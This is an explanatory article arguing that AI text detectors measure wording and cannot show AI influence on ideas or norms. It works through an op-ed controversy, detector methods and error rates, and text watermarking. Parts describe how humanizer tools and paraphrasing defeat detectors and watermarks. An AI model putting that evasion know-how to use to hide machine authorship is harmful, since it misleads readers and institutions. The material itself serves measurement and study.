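# Why text-level detectors cannot measure AI influence on ideas and norms

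## Defining what is to be measured: AI wording, AI ideas and AI influence

AI text detectors are classifiers that estimate, from the wording of a passage, whether a language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude) produced it. People use them to look for undisclosed AI use in student essays, peer reviews and journalism. A broader question is whether AI systems are changing what people argue, how they frame an issue and what they regard as acceptable. People often cite detector scores as evidence on this question too, although the scores are based only on wording.

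A newspaper column shows how AI wording and AI ideas get confused. On 24 August 2026 *The Wall Street Journal* published "Let the Bond Market Speak", in which the investor Stanley Druckenmiller criticised Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent for intervening to hold down yields on US government bonds. The economist Claudia Sahm then posted a result from Pangram, a commercial text detector, that rated the column 100 percent AI. Druckenmiller told NOTUS, in *Billionaire Stanley Druckenmiller’s WSJ Op-Ed Criticizing Bessent Was Written With AI*, "of course I used AI", but denied that AI had written "the whole thing" and said he had rejected many of its suggestions. Paul Gigot, who edits the Journal's opinion pages, replied that the question for him is whether a piece "reflects an author's original argument". In a follow-up column, quoted at length in Roush's *Much ado about artificial intelligence*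 (2026), Gigot compared the AI help with the human help he suspects Druckenmiller had on earlier pieces, and wrote that "in each case the ideas were his".

Gigot's defence concerns the column's argument and Pangram's result concerns its wording, so the two do not contradict each other. Some critics nevertheless read the score as settling both questions. Dossier's opinion blog post *The Wall Street Slop Journal* infers from the 100 percent figure that a prompt went in, an essay came out and Druckenmiller "outsourced his own thinking". That may be how he worked, but the score cannot show it. *IDEALENS* (Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues, 2026) had models write documents from full outlines of human texts, and Pangram 4 flagged 92% of these documents as AI. We should therefore expect a very high score whether a model wrote the column from a one-line prompt or from an outline in which every point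 was Druckenmiller's.

The evidence on Gigot's side is thin too. He produced no chat logs or drafts. In a Taiwanese report, 聯合新聞網's *卓肯米勒批貝森特文掀案外案 網友揪出使用AI工具引起熱議*, Druckenmiller says that the ideas are his and that he has been speaking on the subject for more than fifteen years. That public record is decent evidence that he held the thesis before any chatbot could have suggested it, and even Dossier grants that he says similar things on television. The record is much weaker evidence that he came up with the supporting points and their order. Rajendhran and colleagues also ran the column through IdeaLens, their idea detector, which classifies a document's ideas from an outline of it. It gave a 98.3% probability that the ideas were AI-generated, above its decision threshold of 86.3%. Rajendhran and colleagues call this a model prediction, which is not direct evidence of how anyone wrote the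 piece. The result is also compatible with Druckenmiller's long record, because he could have held the thesis for years and still got new arguments for it from a chatbot.

### Three questions about one text

Prose provenance is the matter of who or what produced the wording of a text, and it is what Pangram estimates. Even here researchers do not agree on the target. Geng and Poibeau (2025), in *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text*, found no consistent or precise definition of "LLM-generated text" in the field. Dycke, Sakharova and colleagues (2026), in *'Your AI Text is not Mine'*, describe what a complete answer would contain and call it the text's genesis: a label of human, AI or mixed for every token (roughly, every word), together with the prompt behind each token that a model produced or altered. Turning such a record into one verdict takes a threshold. In the document-level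 version of their scheme, a text counts as AI if

share of AI tokens ≥ τ,

where τ is a number that somebody has to choose. Take an essay of 400 tokens, 120 of them from a model. Its share is 0.3, so it is an AI text at τ = 0.25 and a human text at τ = 0.5, and the two verdicts involve no disagreement about any fact. The facts themselves are recoverable if someone keeps a log. Dycke and colleagues kept one for more than 350 texts by 99 writers, recording each edit, prompt and model reply. Ordinarily nobody does.

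Idea provenance is who or what produced the claims, events and organisation that a text expresses, whoever worded them. Rajendhran and colleagues base the distinction on a psychological model of writing that separates planning what to say from translating the plan into sentences. The distinction is clear enough for most of a document, but it blurs where the wording is part of the argument. NOTUS picked out one sentence of the column as sounding like AI: "This wasn't liquidity management, it was price management." Chatbots often use this kind of contrast. The sentence is also a framing, meaning a choice of which aspects of an issue to stress and in what terms to judge it, because it invites the reader to judge Bessent's bond purchases as interference with a price. If a model proposed the sentence (nobody has said whether one did), it contributed to Druckenmiller's argument as well as his wording.

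Researchers can label where ideas came from fairly directly when they have the human's contribution on file. *Who Wrote It Is Not Enough* (2026) does this for peer reviews that a language model wrote from a human review. A second model judges whether the content of each sentence in the AI version follows fully, partly or not at all from the human original. Researchers have no such original for a published column. In *Who Wrote This?*, Schnell (2026) describes the making of his own paper as a repeated cycle of human question, AI response, human judgment, AI criticism and human revision. He observes that the finished words contain no complete transcript of that process.

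AI influence is the difference between what people say, believe or expect and what they would have said, believed or expected without AI. Authorship is not part of this definition. A full log of Druckenmiller's chatbot sessions would show who worded each sentence and, to a large extent, who thought of each point, but it would not show what he would have published if he had never used a chatbot.

### Four combinations of ideas and prose

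Because ideas and wording can come from different sources, a text can fall into any of four classes.

| Ideas from | Prose from | Everyday example | Correct verdict from a text detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | A resident counts near-misses at a crossing and writes to the council about them herself | Human |
| Human | AI | A shopkeeper lists his complaints about a supplier and has a chatbot turn the list into a letter | AI |
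| AI | Human | A student asks a chatbot for arguments against school uniforms, closes the window and writes the essay in her own words | Human |
| AI | AI | A blogger types in a title and posts whatever comes back | AI |

Real cases are rarely this easy to classify. In August 2026 the *Financial Times* added a note to a column by the Harvard professor Ricardo Hausmann, saying that AI had condensed a longer draft before he submitted it. The column looks like human ideas in AI prose, but the note, as NOTUS quotes it, does not say who wrote the longer draft. When a person and a model have revised each other's points several times, as in Schnell's account, neither "human" nor "AI" is a correct label for the document as a whole.

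Semafor's *AI writing has already begun to appear on the opinion pages* reports that Pangram labelled 10 of 310 recent guest submissions at three publications as at least 80% AI, and another 40 as partly AI. It suggests on this basis that AI is not yet meaningfully reducing human contributions. These figures are informative about wording, but they could overstate or understate how much AI contributed to the ideas. Some of the 10 may express the writer's own ideas in AI wording, like the shopkeeper's letter, and an unknown number of the other columns may express AI ideas in the writer's own words, like the student's essay.

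Placing a text in one of the four classes does not establish whether AI influenced its content. If the student would have found the same arguments in her textbook, the chatbot supplied her ideas but did not change what she argued. The resident may have started counting near-misses because a friend passed on a chatbot's list of road hazards. In that case, AI influenced her letter even though the observations and sentences are all her own.

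### Influence as a difference between two outcomes

Write Y for whatever outcome is under study. It might be a person's position on a scale from 0 to 10, or simply 1 if a letter makes a certain argument and 0 if it does not. For a person *i*, the influence of AI is

Yᵢ(with AI) − Yᵢ(without AI).

Ana and Ben each consult a chatbot about a proposed charge on cars entering the town centre, then rate their support for it in a survey at 7 out of 10. Without the chatbot, Ana would still have said 7, but Ben would have said 4. The chatbot's influence is therefore 0 points for Ana and 3 for Ben, although both survey answers are 7. Reading what they wrote more closely, or using a better classifier, cannot reveal this difference, because it depends on the answers they would have given without the chatbot. That unobserved outcome is called the counterfactual, and statisticians call the impossibility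 of observing both outcomes for one person the fundamental problem of causal inference.

Researchers estimate the average influence of AI by comparing groups of people who are alike except for their exposure to it. Opposite changes can cancel out in this average. If AI moves one person's opinion up by 3 points on a scale and another's down by 3, the average influence is zero although both people changed their minds.

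"Without AI" also needs defining, because the influence attributed to AI depends on what would have happened otherwise. Without a chatbot, Druckenmiller might have made the same case in clumsier prose, in which case AI had almost no influence on the argument of his column. A member of his staff might have drafted it instead. Gigot relies on this possibility when he points out that politicians and chief executives employ speechwriters. His point is fair for one column but weaker for public debate as a whole, because a speechwriter works for a few clients while a handful of models serve a very large number of writers, so any slant in the models' suggestions would push many columns the same way at once. Druckenmiller might also have written nothing. In that case, AI's influence on the debate about bond yields includes the whole column, even if he thought of every word of the argument himself.

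There is a further complication in that one person's outcome can depend on whether other people use AI. Let Yᵢ(own use, others' use) stand for the outcome under each arrangement. Someone who never touches a chatbot, in a town where many do, has the outcome Yᵢ(no, yes), and the influence on her is

Yᵢ(no, yes) − Yᵢ(no, no).

Spillover is influence that reaches people who did not use AI, through other people or the media. Comparing users with non-users in the same town gives at best an average of Y(yes, yes) − Y(no, yes), which excludes spillover. If non-users have drifted towards the users' views, the comparison will understate AI's influence.

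### Why a norm is not in any single text

A norm is a rule of behaviour that people follow because they expect others to follow it and to approve of following it. If every employee in an office privately thought undisclosed AI help was harmless but believed the others would object to it, they would all disclose their use of AI. This norm consists of the employees' beliefs about one another, so a candid memo in which one of them calls disclosure pointless would give a misleading picture of it.

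The quarrel over the Druckenmiller column was partly about an unsettled rule of this kind. Nover (2026) collected reactions in *Wall Street Journal defends billionaire's use of AI to write op-ed*. The technology investor Jason Calacanis called it "unforgivable" to publish an AI-written piece without a disclosure in the first sentence. Joe Weisenthal, a financial journalist, recalled that prominent people used to sign op-eds written entirely by underlings and that hardly anyone minded. Alex Mahadevan, who runs a media literacy project at the Poynter Institute, said that using AI to write a whole piece for a major outlet breaks current norms of AI use. Newspapers also differ in their rules. The *Financial Times* code prohibits AI in the writing process, while Gigot forbids his own staff to let AI draft a column but is less strict with outside contributors.

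Each of these is a stance (a position for, against or neutral on a question), a house rule or, in Mahadevan's case, one person's report of what the norm is. Whether contributors to opinion pages share a norm of disclosure depends on what they expect of one another, and finding that out means asking them or watching how they respond to each other. AI could therefore shift a norm without changing private opinion. If a forum filled up with AI-written posts that treated some practice as ordinary, members might wrongly conclude that everyone else had come to accept it, and adjust their conduct to match.

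### How an AI framing gets into text that no model wrote

A chatbot might treat the town's proposed charge on cars mainly as a question of fairness to low-paid drivers whenever residents consult it. That framing can then reach the letters page of the local paper by several routes, even if no one pastes in a sentence the chatbot wrote.

The plainest example of AI influence without AI wording is retelling, where a resident reads a chatbot's answer and makes the same case in her own words. In a similar experiment, Rajendhran and colleagues had 17 computer science graduate students and faculty write 50 short stories from outlines of AI-generated stories, without seeing the AI text. Pangram 4 flagged only 8% of what they wrote. This is good evidence that a text detector misses retold ideas, but because the participants were given outlines and were writing fiction, it doesn't show how often people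 retell AI ideas.

A second resident asks for arguments, gets six, and keeps the two that appeal to him. He made the choice himself, but only from the arguments the chatbot gave him. Druckenmiller was doing the same thing when he rejected many suggestions. He reasonably offered this as a sign that he was in charge, but it leaves open where the points he kept came from. People may also choose less deliberately than they think. *Who Owns the Text?* (2026), a study of how to design AI writing tools, warns that writers may accept suggestions without fully registering what they are adopting. The warning is about suggested wording. It seems likely to apply to suggested arguments too, but that is a guess.

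Influence is hardest to detect when it leads a writer to leave something out. A third resident has a son with asthma and would have written about air quality, but she follows the chatbot's list, which does not mention it. No reader could find this influence in her letter, because its effect is a missing paragraph. Detecting it would require comparing her letter with the one she would otherwise have written, or finding that a once common argument had become rare across a large number of letters. There is some reason to expect such omissions, since Rajendhran and colleagues report that their detector tends to score ideas as AI when they leave out costs and limitations. That finding is about documents, and does not show that people who consult a model go on to omit the same points.

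The last route is through other people. A neighbour who has never used a chatbot hears the fairness argument at a public meeting, finds it persuasive and writes in. Geng and Poibeau cite several studies that found traces of AI-generated text in spoken vocabulary. Those traces could have come from AI habits passing from person to person, or from the speakers using chatbots themselves. People can also pick up a word without adopting a framing.

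Idea provenance is also hard to apply to the neighbour's letter. One could credit the argument to her, to the speaker at the meeting, to the chatbot, or to the people whose writing the chatbot learned from, and there is no obvious place to stop. The definition of influence avoids this regress because it depends on whether she would have made the argument in a town without chatbots. This question has an answer, however hard to find, regardless of who thought of the argument first.

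Two groups of people need that answer. The first group treats a community's norms as the standard for AI behaviour. A developer who trains a system to respect what a community finds acceptable relies on the community having formed its views independently of such systems. If earlier models changed those views, the standard is partly a product of the systems it is meant to judge, and a new model could score well because its predecessors had moved public opinion towards their own outputs. The second group treats recent text as a record of independent human opinion, such as a council officer counting letters about the charge or a social scientist sampling posts from the web. If the opinions in *n* letters have an average correlation of ρ with one another, the letters are worth about n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones for estimating the average view, so 1,000 letters with a correlation of only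 0.01 carry as much information as 91 independent letters. Some of that correlation would exist without chatbots, because neighbours influence each other, so the officer needs to know how much AI has added. A text detector would not measure this, because it would classify a letter as human-written whenever a resident had put the chatbot's argument in their own words.

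## Running an AI text detector and reading its score

A text detector scores a passage and labels it AI-generated if the score passes a threshold. Most detectors compute the score either with a likelihood method, which measures how predictable the words are to a language model, or with a classifier trained on labelled examples to recognize model output.

### Likelihood methods

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the text so far, and writes by picking mostly from the probable ones. A likelihood detector feeds a finished passage through such a model and records, at each position, the probability of the token that actually came next. Perplexity condenses these *n* probabilities into one number:

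perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁)).

If four tokens in a row have probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, their perplexity is 2.8, as if the model had been choosing among about three equally likely tokens each time. Four less predictable tokens, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.02, 0.25 and 0.1, have a perplexity of 8.0. The detector treats low perplexity as evidence that AI wrote the text.

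Perplexity also depends on the subject. A standard legal clause is predictable whoever wrote it, so a detector can mistake a human's clause for AI text. A chatbot's story about a beekeeper on Mars can pass as human because the user's request led to surprising words, and the detector does not have the user's prompt. Two methods from 2024 correct for this by comparing the passage with the words a model would be likely to produce at each point in it.

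Fast-DetectGPT, by Bao and colleagues, asks how the actual tokens compare with substitutes that a model might have put in the same places. Its score is

d = (log p(x) − μ) / σ,

where log p(x) is the log-probability of the passage, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of that quantity when a model draws a substitute for each token, keeping the original text before it. Suppose the substitutes average −250 with a standard deviation of 16. A passage at −210 scores 2.5, meaning that nearly any substitution would make it less probable, and this counts as evidence of AI. A passage at −258 scores −0.5, which is more typical of human writing. Bao and colleagues call the score conditional probability curvature, because text from a model tends to sit near a local peak of probability.

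Binoculars, by Hans and colleagues, uses a ratio:

B = log perplexity of the passage / log cross-perplexity.

Cross-perplexity measures how surprising one model's next-token predictions are to a second, closely related model. Perplexity and cross-perplexity both rise when the subject is odd, so the detector divides the first by the second and counts a low ratio as evidence of AI. A chatbot's note about parking might score 2.1 / 3.0 = 0.70 and its story about Mars 3.0 / 4.2 = 0.71, while a person's note about parking scores 3.0 / 3.0 = 1.0. Perplexity alone could not separate the Mars story from the person's note, because it is 3.0 for both.

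### Trained classifiers

The research organisation Epoch AI describes Pangram as a neural classifier that does not use perplexity. Pangram's developers take human documents and have language models write a counterpart to each, called a synthetic mirror. They then train a language model with an added output layer to tell the originals from the mirrors. Because each mirror resembles its original in subject and form, the classifier has to rely on differences in wording. The *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (2024) describes a further round, called hard negative mining, in which the developers run the classifier on more human text, make mirrors of the documents it wrongly flags, and train it again. Pangram also weights the training of version 3.1 so that a false positive is five times less likely than a false negative.

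A trained classifier treats similarity to the AI-written examples in its training data as evidence that AI wrote a text. It can detect patterns that perplexity misses, but its results depend on which models and kinds of text that data includes.

The score itself is easy to misread. Kharisma (2026), in *Pangram 4 review*, explains that the current version labels overlapping windows of 512 tokens, joins the labels into one sequence and calculates

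score = P(AI-generated) + 0.5 × P(AI-assisted).

A score of 0.5 can mean that the passage is certainly AI-assisted, or that it is equally likely to be fully AI or fully human. The percentages in Pangram's reports instead measure how much of the document falls into each class. One sample report gives 80.2% AI-generated, 15.8% AI-assisted and 4% human. The "100 percent AI" that Claudia Sahm posted about the Druckenmiller column should therefore mean that Pangram classed all of the column's text as AI, not that the verdict has a 100 percent probability of being right.

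### How accurate current detectors are

A detector's false positive rate is the share of human texts it labels AI, and its false negative rate is the share of AI texts it labels human. Jabarian and Imas measured both in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), using 1,992 human passages written before 2020. The passages came from novels, news, blogs, résumés and two kinds of customer review, and four language models each wrote a matching passage for every human one. The results below use a threshold of 0.5 for every tool.

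| Detector | Human passages flagged | AI passages missed, depending on the model |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.0% | 1.3% to 2.7% |
| Originality.ai | 0.1% | 2.7% to 37.3% |
| GPTZero | 0.7% | 0.3% to 2.9% |
| RoBERTa (open-source) | 95.0% | 0.5% to 1.8% |

RoBERTa misses few AI texts because it labels nearly every text as AI. The AUROC is a common summary of a detector's performance that does not depend on one threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen AI text scores higher than a randomly chosen human text, so it is 1 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for guessing.

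Pangram has since released a larger model. *Pangram 4 Technical Report* (Glickenhaus, Thai and colleagues, 2026) gives it a false positive rate of 0.0041%, a false negative rate of 0.3396% and an AUROC of 0.9916. The Decoder's *Pangram says its new AI text detector makes only one mistake* notes that these are the company's own tests. According to Kharisma, the false positive rate comes from a million English web samples and the false negative rate from 519,993 texts by 26 models. The three figures cannot all describe one score on one set of documents. A detector that catches 99.66% of AI text while flagging almost no human text must have an AUROC of at least 0.9965, so the published AUROC presumably comes from a harder test or from a different output of the model.

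Outside tests support a very low false positive rate, but none is large enough to confirm Pangram's figure of one error in 24,000. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) ran Pangram 4 on 20,100 web pages from before 2022, and it flagged 2. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) found no false positives for Pangram 4.1 in 9,687 human documents, although one co-author works at Pangram. When a test of N documents finds no errors, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/N, or 0.03% in this case. Kharisma calculates that confirming the company's figure would take roughly 73,000 human documents without an error.

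Results on recent writing are harder to interpret. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports that detectors flagged 9% to 15% of original abstracts from 2023 to 2025, whereas vendors advertise false positive rates below 1%. Some of the writers may have used AI, so these flags are not confirmed errors.

### Why published error rates differ so much

Part of the spread comes from the tools. The RoBERTa detector in Jabarian and Imas's test was trained on the output of GPT-2, a 2019 model, and is a poor guide to text from current models. Good commercial tools also disagree with each other. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) compares Pangram and GPTZero on 1,000 articles, half of which Pangram had labelled AI and half human. The two agreed on 88.2%. GPTZero labelled human 108 of the 500 articles that Pangram had labelled AI, and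 labelled AI only 10 of the 500 that Pangram had labelled human. One cannot say which tool was right without knowing who wrote the articles.

A detector's false positive rate varies with the type of text. Masrour, Spero and colleagues (2026) report in *Pangram 3.3* false positive rates of 0.02% on English academic writing, 0.17% on academic writing put through Google Translate and 0.49% on poetry. They also list bullet points, technical manuals and templated writing as prone to false positives. A detector's accuracy on news articles is therefore weak evidence of its accuracy on product manuals.

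The threshold can matter more than either. In the table above, Originality.ai missed 37.3% of the passages by Claude Opus 4. When Jabarian and Imas instead chose the best threshold for each genre, it missed at most 4.4% in any genre. They chose those thresholds on the same passages they then tested, which makes every tool look more accurate than it would on new text. Someone checking real submissions can't tune the threshold this way because they don't know which submissions are AI-written. Jabarian and Imas therefore recommend that an institution first decide the highest false positive rate it will accept, then set the threshold to meet it and see how much AI text the tool still catches.

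The largest gaps between reported error rates come from disagreement about what counts as an error. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* has a language model lightly edit human abstracts, counts the results as human and finds that Pangram flags 64% to 80% of them and GPTZero 38% to 49%. Kharisma quotes Pangram's own figure of 0.01% for human writing polished with AI, but that is the share its latest version labels *fully* AI. The texts and possibly the versions differ too, but most of the gap could disappear if both tests counted the same label as a mistake. Some benchmarks use the opposite rule. Desai and colleagues count any human text that has passed through a model as AI prose, even in a dataset whose lightest edits change a median of 2% of the words, so they would score an "AI" verdict on a lightly edited abstract as correct rather than as a false positive.

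### Where detectors fail

A text of a few dozen words contains little evidence for a detector to use. On passages under 50 words, Jabarian and Imas found that Pangram's false positive rate rose to 2.5% for restaurant reviews, while GPTZero missed 44% of the news passages by Claude Opus 4. The 44% probably means four passages out of nine, because the error rates for short news passages are nearly all multiples of one ninth. Pangram 4 does not score texts under 50 words.

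**Unfamiliar models, styles and languages.** Pangram acknowledged when it released version 3.3 in May 2026 that the previous version had labelled some text from the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models as human. Any classifier has this problem until its makers add the new models' output to its training data. AI text can also be harder to detect when it imitates a particular author. Epoch AI showed three models five passages by an author and asked for a new piece in the same style. The June 2026 versions of Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai missed 10%, 11% and 18% of these imitations, although they caught almost everything the models wrote from a plain prompt. Scientific writing was hardest, and Pangram missed 16 of Gemini's 33 scientific imitations. Another detector, Binoculars, caught only 15% of the AI texts in the non-English benchmark that Visokay and colleagues used, so they ran it only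 on English pages.

The best-known criticism of detectors comes from Liang and colleagues (2023), who ran seven of them on English test essays by non-native speakers. The average false positive rate was 61.3%, according to a summary by Working Educators. A likely explanation is that people writing in a second language use more common words and constructions, which lowers perplexity. The result is real but too old to quote as a current rate. Masrour and colleagues report no false positives on the same 91 essays, and Pangram reports 0.02% on a larger set of longer non-native texts, against 1.4% for its competitor Turnitin. These are again Pangram's own tests, and developers could have trained on the essays, which have been public since 2023. There is less independent evidence. Kharisma mentions a Brussels university study in which Pangram flagged none of 40 papers by non-native writers, but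 with so few papers the true rate could still be several percent.

**Mixed authorship.** Real co-written texts are harder for detectors to classify than the entirely human or entirely AI texts in the usual tests. On logged texts collected by Dycke and colleagues, Pangram had a false positive rate of 15.5% and GPTZero 11.5% when a text counted as AI if at least half its tokens came from a model. The "human" class included texts that were up to half AI, and Dycke and colleagues counted every verdict other than "human" as AI, so these rates don't measure how often the detectors flag unaided writing.

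Commercial "humanizers" rewrite AI text to evade detectors. In most of Jabarian and Imas's categories, GPTZero missed about half or more of the AI passages rewritten with one of these tools, StealthGPT, while Pangram still caught nearly all the longer ones. In Pangram's own tests, version 4 had a detection rate of 98.83% across 13 humanizers. Yet *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* reports that detectors caught fewer than 4% of the AI rewrites after its humanizing step. The tests used different rewriting tools and texts, so the contrast mostly shows that a detector's success rate against one humanizer does not carry over to another.

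### A theoretical limit on detection

If language models came to write exactly as people do, no detector could work. Sadasivan and colleagues (2023) turned this into a bound that holds for every possible detector:

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

TV is the total variation distance between AI text and human text. It is the largest difference, over all sets of texts, between the probability that an AI text falls in the set and the probability that a human text does. TV is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. The bound follows because the texts a detector flags are one such set, so the share of AI texts it catches can exceed its false positive rate by at most TV, whatever the threshold. This limits the AUROC, which is the area under the curve that plots one rate against the other. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and the best possible AUROC is 0.875 at TV =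 0.5 but only 0.595 at TV = 0.1.

Chakraborty and colleagues (2023) replied that total variation distance (TV) grows with the amount of text, so a detector with enough text can find any difference that remains. Suppose a turn of phrase appears in 60% of AI sentences and 50% of human ones. For a single sentence, TV on this feature is 0.1, which is nearly useless for detection. In 100 independent sentences, the phrase will appear about 60 times in the AI text and 50 times in the human text, give or take 5, and a detector that counts it reaches an AUROC of about 0.92. With 400 sentences, the AUROC rises to about 0.998.

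Both results are correct but apply to different situations. The reply helps an investigator with a thousand posts from one account, but not a teacher with one short essay. Sentences in one document also share a topic and an author, so 100 of them carry less information than 100 independent ones. If a paraphraser removed every difference between AI and human text, more text would not help. At present the bound matters little for ordinary, unparaphrased English. Pangram 4's published error rates, taken at face value, imply a total variation distance of at least 0.996 between its human and AI test sets, though some of that distance could reflect differences in subject matter.

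### Correcting an estimated share for detector errors

A false positive rate is the share of human texts that a detector flags, not the chance that a flagged text is human. Suppose a detector catches 98% of AI texts and flags 0.7% of human ones. In a set of 10,000 essays, 100 of them by AI, it would flag 98 AI essays and about 69 human ones, so roughly four flags in ten would be wrong. At Pangram 4's claimed false positive rate, the expected number of false flags in the same set would be 0.4.

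Someone measuring a whole corpus can allow for such errors without knowing which flags are wrong. Let *p* be the true share of AI texts, *q* the share the detector flags, FPR the false positive rate and FNR the false negative rate. The flagged texts are the AI texts it catches plus the human texts it gets wrong:

q = p(1 − FNR) + (1 − p)FPR.

Solving for the true share gives

p = (q − FPR) / (1 − FNR − FPR).

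The open-weight version of Pangram flagged 1,593 of Visokay and colleagues' 20,100 control pages, or 7.9%, even though the pages came from before 2022. If it flagged 25% of another collection and caught 90% of AI pages, the corrected share of AI pages would be (0.25 − 0.079) / (0.90 − 0.079), or 20.8%. This estimate depends heavily on whether the 7.9% false positive rate also applies to the new collection. A rate of 4% would give 24.4%, and a rate of 12% would give 16.7%.

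Visokay and colleagues applied a more elaborate version of this correction to 5.1 million pages from 2019 to 2026. They let false positive rates vary with language, text length, type of domain and how central a site is in the web's network of links, and carried the uncertainty about those rates into the result. They estimate that 24% of crawlable pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. Without the correction, length alone could have distorted the trend, because pages grew longer over the period and detectors catch more AI in longer text. The correction is still imperfect, because the estimated share for 2019 is between 0.8% and 4.9%, depending on how central the sites are, when hardly anyone could have been publishing AI text. The rise of about 22 percentage points since December 2021 is therefore more dependable than the exact level.

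Matching totals from two detectors are a weaker check than they seem, because the detectors can still label individual articles differently. Suppose Pangram labelled 9% of a set of articles as AI, and GPTZero's labels differed from Pangram's at the rates in the newspaper comparison. GPTZero would then label 8.9% as AI, but the two tools would give different labels to nearly 4% of the articles.

### Two newspapers and a perfect detector

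Suppose a detector always identified AI-written wording correctly. Two newspapers print 100 op-eds each. At Newspaper A, 40 authors plan their op-eds in full themselves and have a chatbot write the prose, while the other 60 use no AI. At Newspaper B, a chatbot produces 5 op-eds entirely, 50 authors ask a chatbot for arguments and write them up themselves, and 45 use no AI.

| | Newspaper A | Newspaper B |
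|---|---|---|
| Human ideas, human prose | 60 | 45 |
| Human ideas, AI prose | 40 | 0 |
| AI ideas, human prose | 0 | 50 |
| AI ideas, AI prose | 0 | 5 |
| **Share the detector reports** | **40%** | **5%** |
| **Share with AI ideas** | **0%** | **55%** |

The detector classifies all 200 op-eds correctly, but anyone who uses it to compare how much the newspapers rely on AI ideas will rank them in the wrong order. Correcting for false positives and false negatives doesn't help, because there are none. The estimate that AI generated 21% of the reviews for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, also describes wording.

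The missing information is easy to specify. If *f* is the share of texts with AI prose, then

share with AI ideas = a·f + b(1 − f),

where *a* is the proportion of AI-worded texts that have AI ideas and *b* is the same proportion among human-worded texts. A detector supplies only *f*. At Newspaper A both *a* and *b* are 0, while at Newspaper B *a* is 1 and *b* is 50/95, or 0.53.

The score may be a reasonable proxy in some settings, such as essays that students generate the night before a deadline, because people who let a chatbot write for them probably let it think for them too. But the size of *b* matters just as much, and it is likely to grow where detectors are in use, because retyping a chatbot's argument is an obvious way to avoid a flag. In Desai and colleagues' test, Pangram 4.1 labelled 96% of the stories that people wrote from AI plans as human, which is the correct result for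 a prose detector. To use the score as a proxy, a researcher would have to measure *a* and *b* on a sample from the same setting where the source of the ideas is known, and check again as habits change.

Detectors do not pick out key ideas within AI-worded text either. Dycke and colleagues evaluated Pangram using F1, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of targets found, and has a maximum of 1. Pangram scored 0.932 at finding documents that were mostly AI. Its score fell to 0.436 when the target was AI sentences that directly answered the writing task or contained a key idea or argument. The score fell because Pangram also flagged AI sentences that contributed no key idea, which counted as errors for this target, and not because it had become worse at recognising AI wording.

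The same gap undermines the popular practice of using detectors to filter AI text out of a corpus and treating the rest as a record of human opinion. The perfect detector removes 5 op-eds from Newspaper B and leaves 95, of which 50 still carry arguments from a chatbot. At Newspaper A, it removes 40 op-eds whose ideas were all human. If a researcher pools the two papers first, 55 of the 200 op-eds have AI ideas, or 27.5%. After filtering, 50 of the remaining 155 do, or 32.3%, so filtering raises the proportion of AI ideas. It also excludes people who have plenty to say but need help with their prose, perhaps because they are writing in a second language, while keeping fluent writers who took their arguments from a chatbot.

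## Looking for a watermark in rewritten text

A text detector depends on unintended differences between AI and human wording, whereas a watermark is a pattern that a model's provider adds deliberately by steering the model's word choices. Readers don't notice the pattern, but a program with the right key can recognise it. False positives can be very rare, since a person could match the pattern only by luck. But the pattern exists only in the particular words the model chose. Paraphrasing removes part of it, and if someone writes up a chatbot's argument in her own words, her text never contains it.

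### How a green-list watermark works

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard example of a text watermark. Before the model picks each token, the watermarking program uses the preceding token to seed a random number generator. The generator splits the vocabulary into a green list, containing a fraction γ of all tokens, and a red list containing the rest. The program adds a constant δ to the model's score for every green token, and the model then draws a token as usual. The same preceding token always produces the same split, so a detector can reconstruct it later.

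With δ = 2, the odds of a green token against a red one rise by a factor of e², or about 7.4. If the green tokens had a combined probability of 0.25, they now have 0.71. The effect is much smaller where the next word is nearly certain. If the model gives "Obama" a probability of 0.99 after "Barack", that probability falls only to 0.93, even when "Obama" is red and every alternative is green. This protects the quality of the text, but it also leaves little of the watermark in predictable passages.

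Detection does not require the model. The detector rebuilds the green list at each position, counts the green tokens *s* among the *T* tokens of the text, and calculates

z = (s − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ)).

Here γT is the number of green tokens expected by chance, and the denominator is the standard deviation of the green-token count. Kirchenbauer and colleagues use a threshold of z > 4, which gives a false positive rate of about 3 in 100,000. In one of their examples, 28 of 36 tokens were green, compared with 9 expected by chance.

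This error rate follows from the random split of the vocabulary, not from a sample of human writing, so it should hold for poetry or second-language English as well as for news. The exception is when a person's text repeats a phrase that happens to be green, because the detector counts the same coincidence each time. Kirchenbauer and colleagues therefore recommend counting each repeated phrase only once.

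*Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, which replaces the green list with a tournament. The system draws, for example, eight candidates for the next token from the model's distribution and pairs them off. A keyed function, seeded by the preceding four tokens, gives each candidate a 0 or a 1. The higher scorer in each pair advances, with ties broken at random, and later rounds use new functions until one token is left. The detector averages these scores over the whole text and checks whether the result is unusually high. Unlike the green list, a tournament with two candidates per match leaves the probability of each next token unchanged on average over the random seeds.

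Google was using SynthID-Text in its Gemini chatbot by 2024. Anthropic now uses a version of it in Claude worldwide, according to Campus Technology's *Anthropic Adding Invisible Watermarks to Claude-Generated Text* (2026). OpenAI has its own scheme, called textGrain.

### What rewriting does to the score

With γ = 0.25, a 200-token passage would have about 50 green tokens by chance. If a model with a green-list watermark writes the passage and half the tokens are green, z is (100 − 50) / 6.12, or about 8.2, so the detector finds the watermark easily.

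Suppose someone rewrites the passage and 30% of the pairs of neighbouring tokens survive. Pairs matter because each token's colour depends on the token before it. The second token in a surviving pair is still green half the time, and the other tokens are green a quarter of the time. The green share is therefore 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.25 = 32.5%, and z drops to about 2.4, which is below the threshold.

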